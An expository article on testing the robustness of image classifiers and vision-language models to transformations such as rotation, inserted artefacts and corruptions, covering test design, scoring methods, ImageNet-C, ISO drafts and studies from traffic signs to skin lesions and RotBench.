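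A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on its training data but 17.1% on the test data, because it had learned the colours. When the researchers trained a second network with random changes to the digits' hue and position, it scored 72.1% on the training data and 74.1% on the test data, close to the highest score possible from shape alone. A comparison on digits with the original colours would have favoured the first network, even though it did much worse on the test data.

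However, a drop in accuracy after such a transformation does not always indicate a fault in the model. On a set of photographs, paintings and drawings of animals, people and objects, random rotation during training made results much worse. Ilse and colleagues suggest that the models had been relying on animals and people usually being upright. If that is also true where the model will be used, relying on it may be reasonable.

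### Frames, rulers and glasses

*Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2025) applied this kind of test to features that people had found in real images of skin lesions and faces. One task was to classify close-up photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Many of these photographs have black frames around the edge or show ruler marks. In about 4,000 labelled images, frames appeared in 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones. In a second dataset, for classifying faces as male or female, an automatic detector found glasses on 11% of the men and 1.4% of the women.

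The researchers compared each model's predictions on every test image before and after inserting a frame, a ruler or a pair of glasses. They repeated this with several versions of each object and averaged the results. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changed. They also measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds.

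They tested two convolutional networks, DenseNet and EfficientNet, which build up their answer from small patches of the image, and a Vision Transformer, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. Inserting a black frame changed DenseNet's answer on 26% of the lesions, EfficientNet's on 7% and the Vision Transformer's on 67%. The Vision Transformer had the highest F1 of the three on the original images, at 89%, but its F1 fell to 32% when the frame was added. Anyone choosing a model by its original score would therefore have chosen the one that frames affected most.

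The direction of the changes also makes random confusion an unlikely explanation. With frames, at least 95% of the changed answers went from benign to malignant. A test set with mostly benign lesions would produce mostly such changes even if the frames only confused the model, but rulers inserted into the same images mostly changed answers from malignant to benign. With glasses, between 79% and 90% of the changes went from female to male, in a test set with almost equal numbers of men and women.

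The ruler result would have been hard to predict by counting how often rulers appear with each type of lesion. The researchers cite earlier work that links rulers to benign lesions, but in their own table rulers appear with 29% of malignant lesions and 21% of benign ones. The insertion test showed which type the models had learned to associate with rulers.

Their remedy was to insert the same kinds of objects into training images at random, regardless of class, so that the objects no longer predicted the label. They used different frames and glasses for training and testing, and tried several insertion probabilities. At 50%, which they consider generally the best compromise, the results for skin lesions were as follows:

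| Object and network | Changed answers, ordinary training | Changed answers, with insertion | F1 on untouched images, ordinary training | F1 on untouched images, with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, DenseNet | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Frame, EfficientNet | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| Frame, Vision Transformer | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Ruler, DenseNet | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
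| Ruler, EfficientNet | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Ruler, Vision Transformer | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

The remedy clearly worked against frames in two of the networks. For glasses, it reduced the number of changed answers by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2. But Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues are too generous when they summarise their results as a reduction of "two times to more than 50 times" with a negligible increase in errors. The largest factors come from choosing the best insertion probability for each network after seeing the results. At an insertion probability of 50%, the factors range from 1.1 to 39, and in two of the six skin lesion cases, F1 on untouched images fell by more than seven points.

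Some of the variation is probably chance. DenseNet's F1 after ordinary training is 88.2% in one set of results and 89.6% in the other, although neither involved inserted objects. The Vision Transformer changed more answers with the remedy than without it when 75% of the training images contained rulers.

### What a transformed set still misses

Researchers could insert frames, rulers and glasses only because someone had already noticed them. The same count of skin images grouped artefacts other than frames, rulers and hair under "others". These appeared in 41% of malignant cases and 21% of benign ones, a bigger imbalance than for rulers, but the study did not insert any of them. Its models could depend on one of these artefacts and still pass all the tests. Annotating natural variation by hand, as people did for the photographs in ImageNet-X, can suggest more features to test, but only ones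 that the annotators record.

A model trained to ignore some misleading features may still rely on others. In a simulation with five misleading features, Ilse and colleagues added random noise to between one and five of them during training. The model did as well as one that never received the misleading features only when all five had noise added. They point out that in real data there is usually no way to check that every misleading feature has been identified.

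A paired comparison also doesn't measure the effect of conditions that are the same in every picture. If all 2,000 signs were photographed in daylight, the test measures the effect of rotation only in daylight, and the effect at night could be larger.

Two variations together may reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a classifier can recognise a sign by either its colours or its shape. Darkness hides the colours and rotation makes the shape harder to match, but each leaves the other cue intact. Accuracy might be 95% on the originals, 92% on dark copies and 90% on rotated ones, but 70% on copies that are both dark and rotated. The separate drops add up to 8 points, while the combined drop is 25. The extra 17 points come from an interaction between the two variations, which a tester cannot detect by applying one transformation at a time.

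The skin lesion study inserted frames and rulers separately and left combinations to future work, although a real photograph can contain both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten transformations form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each transformation can also vary in strength. A sensible start is to test variations that are likely to occur together in use, such as darkness and rain, and pairs that remove different cues.

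## How is such a test built and scored?

A tester who has chosen a variation still has to decide how far to take it, which settings to try, where in the software to apply it and how large a loss would count as a failure. For the sign classifier, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Name the variation precisely enough for someone else to apply it, for example "rotation about the centre of the image, in degrees".
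2. Take its range from the domain of use. If a survey of the roads finds hardly any signs leaning by more than 15 degrees, test from 15 degrees left to 15 degrees right.
3. Choose the settings within that range, either as a fixed grid, such as every 5 degrees, or as random draws.
4. Apply the transformation to the image as it comes from the camera, before the model's own preprocessing.
5. Store the transformed copies, or generate them at run time and record the random seeds and the versions of the software libraries.
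6. Run the model on the originals and the copies, and calculate the scores.
7. Compare the scores with a threshold set before the model ran.

### Choices that affect the result

Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, calls a variation definable if the tester can describe it explicitly, quantify it and control it systematically. Rotation is easy to specify this way. Changing the background behind a sign is harder, because there is no natural unit for how much a street differs from a field. The tester has to construct one, for instance by measuring the distance between two pictures in a neural network's internal representation.

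A fixed grid rotates every image by the same angles, which makes it easy to plot accuracy against angle and to compare two models. But it can miss a narrow weakness. If the classifier fails only between 11 and 13 degrees to the right, a grid with steps of 5 degrees has no angle in that band. Ten random angles between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right will all miss the band about half the time. If every image gets its own random angle instead, about 133 out of 2,000 images land in the band, and a plot of errors against angle should show the problem. This design estimates average accuracy well, but it doesn't show how the classifier does on any one image at several angles.

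The result can depend on when the tester transforms the image, because most systems adjust an image before the network receives it. Suppose the sign classifier's software rescales every picture to the same average brightness. If the tester halves the pixel values before this step, roughly as dusk would, the rescaling largely restores them. If the tester halves them afterwards, the network receives a darker picture than it ever would on the road, and the test shows a weakness that the finished system doesn't have. Shrinking causes a similar problem, since rotating a picture after it has been shrunk to 32 pixels wide blurs it more than rotating the full-size photograph first.

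Storing the transformed copies lets everyone test the same pixels. Generating them at run time saves disk space and makes it easy to add angles, but the tester must be able to reproduce them. Reusing the same seed, the number from which software computes its random choices, reproduces the angles. The pixels may still differ if a newer version of the library interpolates differently, so the tester should also record the version. Comparing checksums, short codes computed from the files' contents, shows whether two people tested the same images.

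### Four scores

Let *n* be the number of images and *K* the number of settings, here angles. Write *c*ᵢₛ = 1 if the model is right on image *i* at setting *s*, and 0 if it is wrong, with *s* = 0 for the untouched original. The accuracy at one setting is then

*A*ₛ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢₛ.

The usual scores follow from this, except for the flip rate, which uses the model's answers *f* directly:

| Score | Formula |
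|---|---|
| Accuracy drop at setting *s* | *A*₀ − *A*ₛ |
| Flip rate at setting *s* | (number of images with *f*(*t*ₛ(*x*ᵢ)) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ)) / *n* |
| Average-case accuracy | (1/*K*) Σₛ *A*ₛ |
| Worst-case accuracy | (1/*n*) Σᵢ minₛ *c*ᵢₛ |

The minimum in the fourth row is 1 only if the model is right about that image at every setting. This minimum and the average in the third row are taken over the *K* tested settings, and a report should state whether those include the untouched original.

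The flip rate is never smaller than the accuracy drop and is often larger. In the earlier example with 2,000 signs, accuracy fell by 5 points, but 140 answers changed between right and wrong, which is 7% of the set. A further 82 signs were wrong both times, and some of those answers may have changed from one wrong type to another. If all of them did, the flip rate would be 11.1%. (With only two classes this can't happen, because there is only one wrong answer to give.)

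Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ even more. If a model is tested on 100 images at five angles and is 90% accurate at each angle, it makes 50 errors in total and its average-case accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is the share of images it gets right at all five angles, which depends on how the errors are spread. If it fails on the same ten images every time, worst-case accuracy is also 90%. If it fails on ten new images at each angle, it gets 50 images wrong at one angle each, and worst-case accuracy is 50%. If errors were independent across angles, worst-case accuracy would be about 0.9⁵, or 59%.

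These patterns suggest different faults. If the model misclassifies ten signs at every angle, those signs may be dirty or badly lit, and the tester can check whether the model also gets the upright originals wrong. Fifty signs that it misclassifies at one angle each are better evidence that its answer depends on orientation.

Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds angles. With ten angles and 90% accuracy at each, it could be as low as zero. Two worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same settings, and a model tested at three angles tends to look better than one tested at thirty.

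Which score matters depends on the use. A car usually passes a given sign at one angle, so average-case accuracy is closer to what its driver experiences. Worst-case accuracy is more relevant if someone could choose the angle to cause an error. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, average robustness over common corruptions but define robustness to an adversary by a minimum. Read literally, their formula for the adversary takes the minimum, over perturbations, of the accuracy on the whole set, so the same perturbation applies to every image. In the five-angle example, that would give 90% under either pattern of errors, so it helps to check which minimum a report has used.

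An average also depends on how the tester weights the angles. Suppose a test extends to 25 degrees, with these invented results:

| Lean | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 97% | 92% | 80% | 63% |
| Share of leaning signs on the road | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |

Average-case accuracy is 86% if all angles are weighted equally and about 96% if they are weighted by how often they occur. Neither figure shows that accuracy starts to fall at about 20 degrees. Liao objects to single scores for this reason, and gives the example of a model that works on rotations below 10 degrees and fails on larger ones. Such a model gets a poor average but may still be useful. Reporting accuracy at every angle requires no extra testing, since the tester has already measured it.

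### Scores for object detectors

A detector returns several boxes with labels, so "the answer changed" needs a more detailed definition. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, describe how IBM documents its AI models, and include the sheet for a detector of 80 kinds of object. The test behind it added noise, blur and other damage to 100 photographs at five strengths and compared the detector's output before and after, using three scores:

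- Detection stability is the share of altered images in which the detector draws as many boxes as it did on the original.
- Set stability is the number of object types that appear in both outputs, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Bounding-box stability is the number of pixels inside a box in both outputs, divided by the number inside a box in either.

In the sheet's example, the detector finds a person and a teddy bear in the original and a person and a dog in the altered copy. Both outputs have two boxes, so detection stability is 1. The outputs share one of three object types, so set stability is 0.33. The boxes cover nearly the same area, which gives a bounding-box stability of 0.94. Across the test images, even the mildest noise or blur reduced the detector's stability to about 50%.

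Like the flip rate, these scores measure consistency, because they don't use the dataset's labels. They can also miss a serious change. Suppose a picture shows a person on the left and a dog on the right, and after the alteration the detector draws the same two boxes but swaps their predicted classes. All three scores would be 1, although both new answers are wrong. The tester could catch this by matching each box, in both versions of the image, with the labelled object it covers. After a rotation, the tester would also have to rotate the original boxes before comparing areas.

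Score names are not standardised either. In the same sheet, the section on deliberate attacks uses "detection stability" to mean the share of images in which the detector draws at least as many boxes as before, so extra boxes no longer lower the score.

### ImageNet-C, a stored transformed test set

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known example of a stored transformed test set, ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions, all with the original label. Where a real corruption would vary at a given severity, the software also varies it between images, for example by generating different fog for each one.

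Publishing a fixed set was meant to stop researchers from changing the test criteria or picking the corruptions on which their own method did best. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noise test also includes slight compression damage.

To summarise 75 error rates in one number, they first allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Let *E*(*s*, *c*) be a network's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *B*(*s*, *c*) the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the baseline. The corruption error is

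CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *B*(*s*, *c*),

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7%. On untouched photographs, its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% as high, so corruption cost it much of its lead. Another network, SqueezeNet, did slightly better than AlexNet on the untouched photographs, with an error rate of 41.8%, but had an mCE of 104.4%.

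Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error on untouched images before dividing. The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the baseline's error rate rises from 40% on untouched images to 80% on corrupted ones, and a newer network's rises from 20% to 68%. The newer network's corruption error is 68/80, or 85%, which is better than the baseline, but its relative corruption error is 48/40, or 120%, which is worse. Something like this happened between AlexNet and ResNet. In their abstract, they describe the change in relative robustness as negligible, but elsewhere they suggest that robustness "in itself" declined.

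The relative score probably makes weak networks look more robust than they are. A network that already errs on 80% of corrupted images can't get much worse, and one that guesses at random loses no accuracy. The plain accuracy drop has the same problem, so neither measure can be interpreted without the accuracy itself.

The baseline also gives the corruptions unequal weight. If AlexNet's error rate were 50% under changed brightness and 90% under noise, nine extra points of error would raise the corruption error for brightness by 18 points and for noise by only 10. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, therefore also gives the plain average of the error rates. It mentions that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and names the source of its own data and AlexNet figures. Researchers still need to record exactly what they ran, even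 when they use a well-known public dataset.

ImageNet-C contains no rotations, but a companion set, ImageNet-P, does. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which the picture gradually rotates, tilts, brightens or changes in some other way. The main score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the network's answer differs from its answer on the frame before. This is different from comparing each frame with the original. Suppose a sequence has 31 frames and the answer changes once, halfway through. The flip probability is 1/30, or about 3%, yet half of the later frames have a different answer from the first. (For sequences of random noise, where no frame leads to the next, they do compare with the first frame. Confusingly, their "flip rate" is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's.)

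Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the benchmark to measure how networks handle corruptions they were not trained on, as people handle a new photo filter. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, is allowed. They also supply four extra corruptions, one for each group, so that researchers can tune networks without using the 15 test corruptions.

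The rule leaves some room for interpretation. For instance, it permits training with uniform noise, which is not one of the 15 corruptions but closely resembles one of them, Gaussian noise. If a network is trained this way, its score on noise is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar corruptions than its score on fog.

### Thresholds and the ISO draft

ImageNet-C can be used to rank networks, but it has no pass mark. A carmaker needs one to decide whether to put a classifier in a car. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a proposed standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, addresses this. It belongs to the same series as ISO/IEC's 2021 document on robustness.

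DIS stands for Draft International Standard, and the text dates from 8 December 2025. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO record on the website of Serbia's standards institute. In June 2026, the ISO catalogue still listed it as under development, so its requirements may change.

The draft describes several ways to assess robustness, two of which fit transformed test sets. In an assessment by performance drop, the tester measures performance in the same way under expected and unexpected conditions and takes the difference. In a direct assessment, the tester models one specific disturbance, defines how the system should respond, and counts the test cases in which it fails to respond that way. For a sign classifier that should give the same answer at any tested angle, the first method yields the accuracy drop and the second yields the flip rate.

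The choice of method can determine whether a model passes. The classifier with 2,000 signs lost 5 points of accuracy but had a flip rate of at least 7%. With a limit of 6% for both, it would pass by performance drop and fail by direct assessment. ISO recommends direct assessment mainly for conditions inside the domain of use, and performance drop mainly for conditions outside it. The draft does not follow this division very strictly, since its examples for performance drop include changes in light and weather, which any car encounters.

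For either method, the tester must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it by the task, the domain, the particular use and established good practice. The draft gives no numbers. If developers set no threshold at the outset, they must set one during design and development, using a baseline measurement. This is sensible when nobody knows what is achievable, but it lets developers choose a threshold they already expect the model to meet. Taking the baseline from an earlier model or from separate images would reduce this risk.

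A system counts as robust in the tested respect if its measured drop or failure rate is below the threshold. This rule ignores sampling error. The sign classifier's measured drop of 5 points had a 95% interval from 3.9 to 6.1, so it would pass with a limit of 5.5 points, although its true drop could well be above that limit. A stricter tester would require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit. The rule also sets no minimum accuracy. A classifier that answers "30" to every sign would pass, because it has no flips and its accuracy doesn't fall when the signs lean. ISO treats robustness as building on performance, which other standards cover, but a robustness threshold is safe only alongside an accuracy threshold.

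The draft also distinguishes three kinds of dataset:

| Kind of dataset | What it contains | Example for leaning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | Ordinary items from the domain, which the tester transforms during the test | The original test images |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs of items, one normal and one abnormal | Each upright image with its rotated copy |
| Set-level contrastive data | Two separate sets, possibly of different sizes and from different sources | Photographs of upright signs, and of other signs that really lean |

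Each pair in instance-level data should be a minimal pair, meaning that its two members differ only in the property under test. An upright photograph and a rotated copy with black corners are not quite a minimal pair, because the corners differ as well as the orientation. Putting the same circular mask on both images brings them closer to a minimal pair.

Under the draft, testers must document how they obtained their data, including every tool or algorithm that selected, generated or transformed it. They must also test disturbances separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.

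### Deciding what to test first

Few teams can test every variation and combination. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification on testing AI systems published in November 2025, bases the choice on risk, which combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity (ISO, 2025). The team lists what could go wrong, estimates the probability and severity of each event, ranks the risks and decides which to treat by testing. For the sign classifier, misreading a leaning stop sign might be rare but dangerous, while misreading a slightly faded parking sign might be common and harmless. The team would then run the rotation test first.

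The specification adds two levels of testing to those that software engineers already use. Data quality testing examines the data that developers use to produce the model. Model testing examines the model by itself, before developers combine it with the rest of the system. A transformation test fits naturally into model testing, but the team can repeat it on the complete system, where the camera's software and the preprocessing may change the result.

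A rotated copy of a training image shouldn't count as test data, because the model has already learned the sign it shows, along with its label. ISO considers it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use. For the rotation test, this means reusing the same rotated copies or regenerating them with the same seeds and library versions. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from the test rather than the model.

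## What have these tests found in image systems?

Image systems that scored well on unaltered pictures have often failed when testers rotated, shifted or cropped the pictures. The failure rate depends on the system, how hard the testers searched for failures, and how they counted them. Developers have since replaced most of the networks tested before 2025, but the studies from that period used the largest test sets. They also show how systems perform after training meant to remove this weakness.

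### Small rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, first published in 2017, Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers on three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (photographs 32 pixels wide, in ten classes) and ImageNet. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10 and 24 for ImageNet.

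They applied these changes in two ways. In the random test, each image got a rotation and shift drawn at random. In the grid test, the software tried 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts in every combination, or 775 settings, and counted an image as correct only if the network was right at all of them. The first test estimates average-case accuracy and the second measures worst-case accuracy. These are the results for networks with ordinary training:

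| Dataset | Untouched | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 settings | Worst of 31 angles, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

On CIFAR10, randomly rotating and shifting the images lowered accuracy by almost 32 percentage points, which revealed the problem without a search for bad angles. On MNIST, random changes lowered accuracy by only 5 points, but the network misclassified about three-quarters of the digits under at least one combination of rotation and shift.

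The ImageNet figures also show that some photographs are much easier to misclassify than others. If errors had occurred independently, with 63.4% accuracy at each setting, practically no photograph would have been classified correctly at all 775 settings, but 31.4% were. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failures per image and found that most images failed at only a few settings, while a significant fraction failed at 20% or more.

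The angles that caused errors were also scattered. A network could be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 14. Testing in steps smaller than the 2 degrees used here might therefore have found more failures.

Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 15.4% on the larger black canvas, which kept the whole picture in the frame. That is about half the accuracy without the canvas, so the corners that rotation cuts off did not cause the low accuracy.

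How the tester searches matters a great deal. The usual way to attack a network through tiny pixel changes is to follow the gradient, which means repeatedly adjusting the input in whichever direction most increases the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with rotations and shifts, taking 200 steps per image, and compared it with picking the worst of ten random settings:

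| Search method | CIFAR10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient search did badly because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search stops at the first one it reaches. Anyone relying on it would have reported the ImageNet network as twice as robust as the grid showed. Ten random guesses did better, using only the network's answers and no access to its internal workings.

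A network's robustness to one kind of change was also a poor guide to its robustness to another. The researchers used rotations and shifts to test networks trained to resist tiny pixel changes. On MNIST, such a network had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR10, it did slightly better than the ordinary network, at 6.0% compared with 2.8%, but was 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

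### Networks trained on the same changes

Engstrom and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of rotating and shifting the training images too, in two ways. In the first, they rotated and shifted each image by random amounts within the tested range every time they trained the network on it. In the second, they made ten such random copies of the image, ran the network on all ten and trained it on the copy with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower.

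| Dataset and training | Untouched | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR10, random settings | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR10, hardest of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random settings | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, hardest of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

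After training on random settings, the CIFAR10 network lost no accuracy on the random test, but on the grid test it still got 41% of the images wrong in at least one setting. The same training nearly solved the problem on MNIST, where it raised worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%.

On ImageNet, training on randomly altered photographs raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on untouched photographs by 10. The network did better on randomly altered photographs than on untouched ones, probably because it had seen almost no untouched ones in training. Training on the hardest of ten altered copies of each photograph avoided the drop in accuracy on untouched photographs and raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points.

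The researchers also tried test-time augmentation, which takes the most common answer over several randomly altered copies of each image. Together with the harder training, this brought worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR10 and 56% on ImageNet. Without the harder training, test-time augmentation reduced the ordinary CIFAR10 network's accuracy on untouched images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues tested two traffic sign classifiers that had also trained on rotated images. A large network that had first trained on ImageNet correctly classified 99.0% of the untouched German test signs, and a smaller network trained only on signs correctly classified 97.4%. The researchers report a robustness score, which is the share of images that a network gets right under every tested version of a change, out of those it got right untouched.

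To explain the score, they use a hypothetical network with 86.5% robustness to rotations of up to 15 degrees. In the actual test, both networks scored at least 93.9% for each of rotations, Gaussian noise, and changes of brightness and hue. Multiplying the score by accuracy on unaltered images gives worst-case accuracy over the whole test set, which was at least 93.0% for the large network and at least 91.5% for the small one.

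Both networks did much worse on several other changes that their training had not included, although Gaussian noise, also absent from training, did little harm. They scored very low on signs with stickers. Making the whole picture brighter or darker did little harm, but making some parts brighter and others darker, as sunlight and shadow do, caused many more errors. When every pixel could change slightly, the small network still got about half of the images right. The large one got almost none right, although it was more accurate on untouched signs. Berghoff and colleagues think these differences are at least partly due to which changes were included in training.

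Their results also show two changes interacting. The robustness score was 94.7% for shifting the sign, 93.0% for rescaling it and 85.5% for doing both. So 5.3% of the images failed under some shift and 7.0% under some rescaling, which together is at most 12.3% of the images. But 14.5% failed when the test combined the two. If the ranges were the same in all three tests, at least 2.2% of the images passed under each change separately and failed only under the combination.

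The researchers trained their networks with very limited resources and expected carmakers' systems to be more robust. Their figures describe two research networks and don't measure the failure rate of cars on the road.

### Skin lesions near the threshold

Training on altered images helped less than expected in a medical test. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, built networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, and trained them on images with the standard random changes, such as to rotation, brightness and contrast. The networks did about as well as dermatologists, or better. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the test images, changed their brightness and contrast, and checked whether the networks' decisions changed.

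Rotation is an unusually clean test here because a mole has no right way up. Its orientation in a photograph depends on how the camera was held, so it can't be evidence of cancer.

One test set contained 101 lesions whose photographs had been sent to dermatologists for remote assessment. For 16 of these lesions (15.8%), at least one change to the image reversed the network's decision. Since there were only two possible answers, the network must have been wrong about each of the 16 at least once. Across all the test sets, such changes led to wrong answers on 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

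The network's estimates barely changed in most cases. Over three of the test sets, the median change in the estimated probability of melanoma was 1.4 percentage points. But the decision depends on a threshold, which the researchers set at 20.9% for the set of 101 lesions so that the network would catch about the same share of melanomas as dermatologists did. A lesion that scores 20% in one orientation and 22% in another therefore moves from reassurance to a possible biopsy. Many reversals may come from such small changes. A tester can detect this only by recording both the decisions and the probabilities, because the average change in probability does not show whether any decisions reversed.

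Young and colleagues were surprised that the networks failed on kinds of change they had trained on. They suggest this happened because an image can be altered in infinitely many ways and training covers only some of them. The use of a worst-case measure probably contributed too, since a lesion counted as inconsistent if any one of the changes reversed the decision. The CIFAR10 results show how far worst-case accuracy can fall below the average after this kind of training.

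The study also compared the software's changes with natural variation, which few studies do. For 79 lesions in the same collection, the clinic had taken several photographs during one visit, for example from different angles or distances. For 24 of these lesions (30%), the network's decision differed between photographs. This rate is not strictly comparable with the rate for the software's changes, because the two come from different groups of lesions and different numbers of pictures. Still, the software's changes seem to have understated how much the decision varies when a person takes another photograph.

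Test-time augmentation did not improve the network's ability to separate melanomas from moles.

### Naming the rotation, and answering despite it

Testers can ask a vision-language model how an image has been rotated, a question that rarely arises with ordinary classifiers. Identifying the rotation is a different ability from answering questions about the rotated image correctly, and a model can have either without the other.

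Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested the first ability. They collected 350 photographs of people, places and everyday scenes, and removed those whose orientation people could not tell, such as a table seen from directly above. They cropped the pictures to squares so that the shape of the frame would not give the answer away. Then they turned each one counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked the model to choose the angle from four options. These are the results on a subset of 50 harder images, for which they also tested people:

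| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

A model that always noticed when a picture lay on its side, but then guessed the direction, would have scores at 90 and 270 degrees that add up to 100%. Most of the stronger models come close to this. For GPT-4o, a second experiment supports the explanation. Niu and colleagues showed it 300 pictures turned a quarter counter-clockwise and the same 300 turned a quarter clockwise, and asked only for the direction. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the first group and 259 of the second, so its answer had almost nothing to do with the picture. (The paper's text credits it with 52 correct answers on the clockwise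 pictures, but the table shows 41.)

The explanation doesn't fit GPT-5, even though its two scores add up to exactly 100%. GPT-5 did considerably better when it had to choose only between clockwise and counter-clockwise. In the four-way test, its mistake was often to take a sideways picture for an upright or upside-down one, or the reverse.

Giving the models captions, depth maps or instructions to reason step by step brought small and inconsistent gains. Taking a majority vote across rotated copies worked better for GPT-4o. The researchers rotated each test picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model how far each version was rotated, subtracted the rotation they had added and took the most common answer. One of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, the two orientations GPT-4o handles well. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 88% on pictures originally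 rotated by 90 degrees and from 21% to 86% on those rotated by 270, but fell from 87% to 86% on upright pictures and from 85% to 80% on upside-down ones. The method needs four runs per picture and only works if the picture was originally rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.

Further training on 1,000 other photographs did not solve the problem for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model then recognised about 80% of upside-down pictures, but its scores at 90 and 270 degrees kept fluctuating, with one rising as the other fell.

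In RotBench the correct answer is the angle of rotation, which changes with every turn, so the results don't measure robustness in the sense of the traffic sign example. A model that ignored orientation could describe every rotated photograph perfectly and still do no better than the 25% expected from guessing. A loose comparison with Wang and colleagues' ROTOUTBENCH, which used different models and pictures, suggests that models can be much better at recognising rotated content than at detecting the rotation. A small Qwen2.5-VL model in ROTOUTBENCH read upside-down strings of characters almost perfectly, while the larger one in RotBench recognised only 3% of upside-down photographs as upside down. A low RotBench score matters mainly where the task depends on the angle, for example when a camera is mounted on a robot arm. The models tested in RotBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer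 ones may do better.

Mithila (2026) tested the second ability in a master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*. Mithila asked Gemma-3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to describe nine pictures rotated to fixed angles. One chapter lists four angles and another lists six, including 45 and 60 degrees. Mithila switched off the model's randomness and used the same prompt each time, requesting a factual description and instructing the model to say when something was not clearly visible. Mithila coded the descriptions by hand, noting whether the person, their age and gender, and the scene stayed the same.

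Gemma-3 correctly described an elderly man with deep wrinkles when the picture was upright, but called him a proboscis monkey when it was rotated 90 degrees and a gorilla at 180. When a picture of a herder standing in front of horses was rotated, the model described a man lying down beneath the reflection of a dog, then a man hanging upside down over water, then a grieving man in front of sheep. For four of the nine pictures, Mithila flagged a description as biased or hallucinated. For the other five, rotation changed the mood of the description, sometimes a lot, but not the people or things it identified.

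These cases show that such failures happen, which matters because anyone can download the model, but they don't show how often. Mithila chose some of the pictures because the model had already failed on them, so the result of four out of nine can't be used to estimate the rate on ordinary photographs. There is also some doubt about the coding, because one passage says that the model described a young man in a woollen hat as female at 270 degrees, and another says that the description had partly recovered by then.

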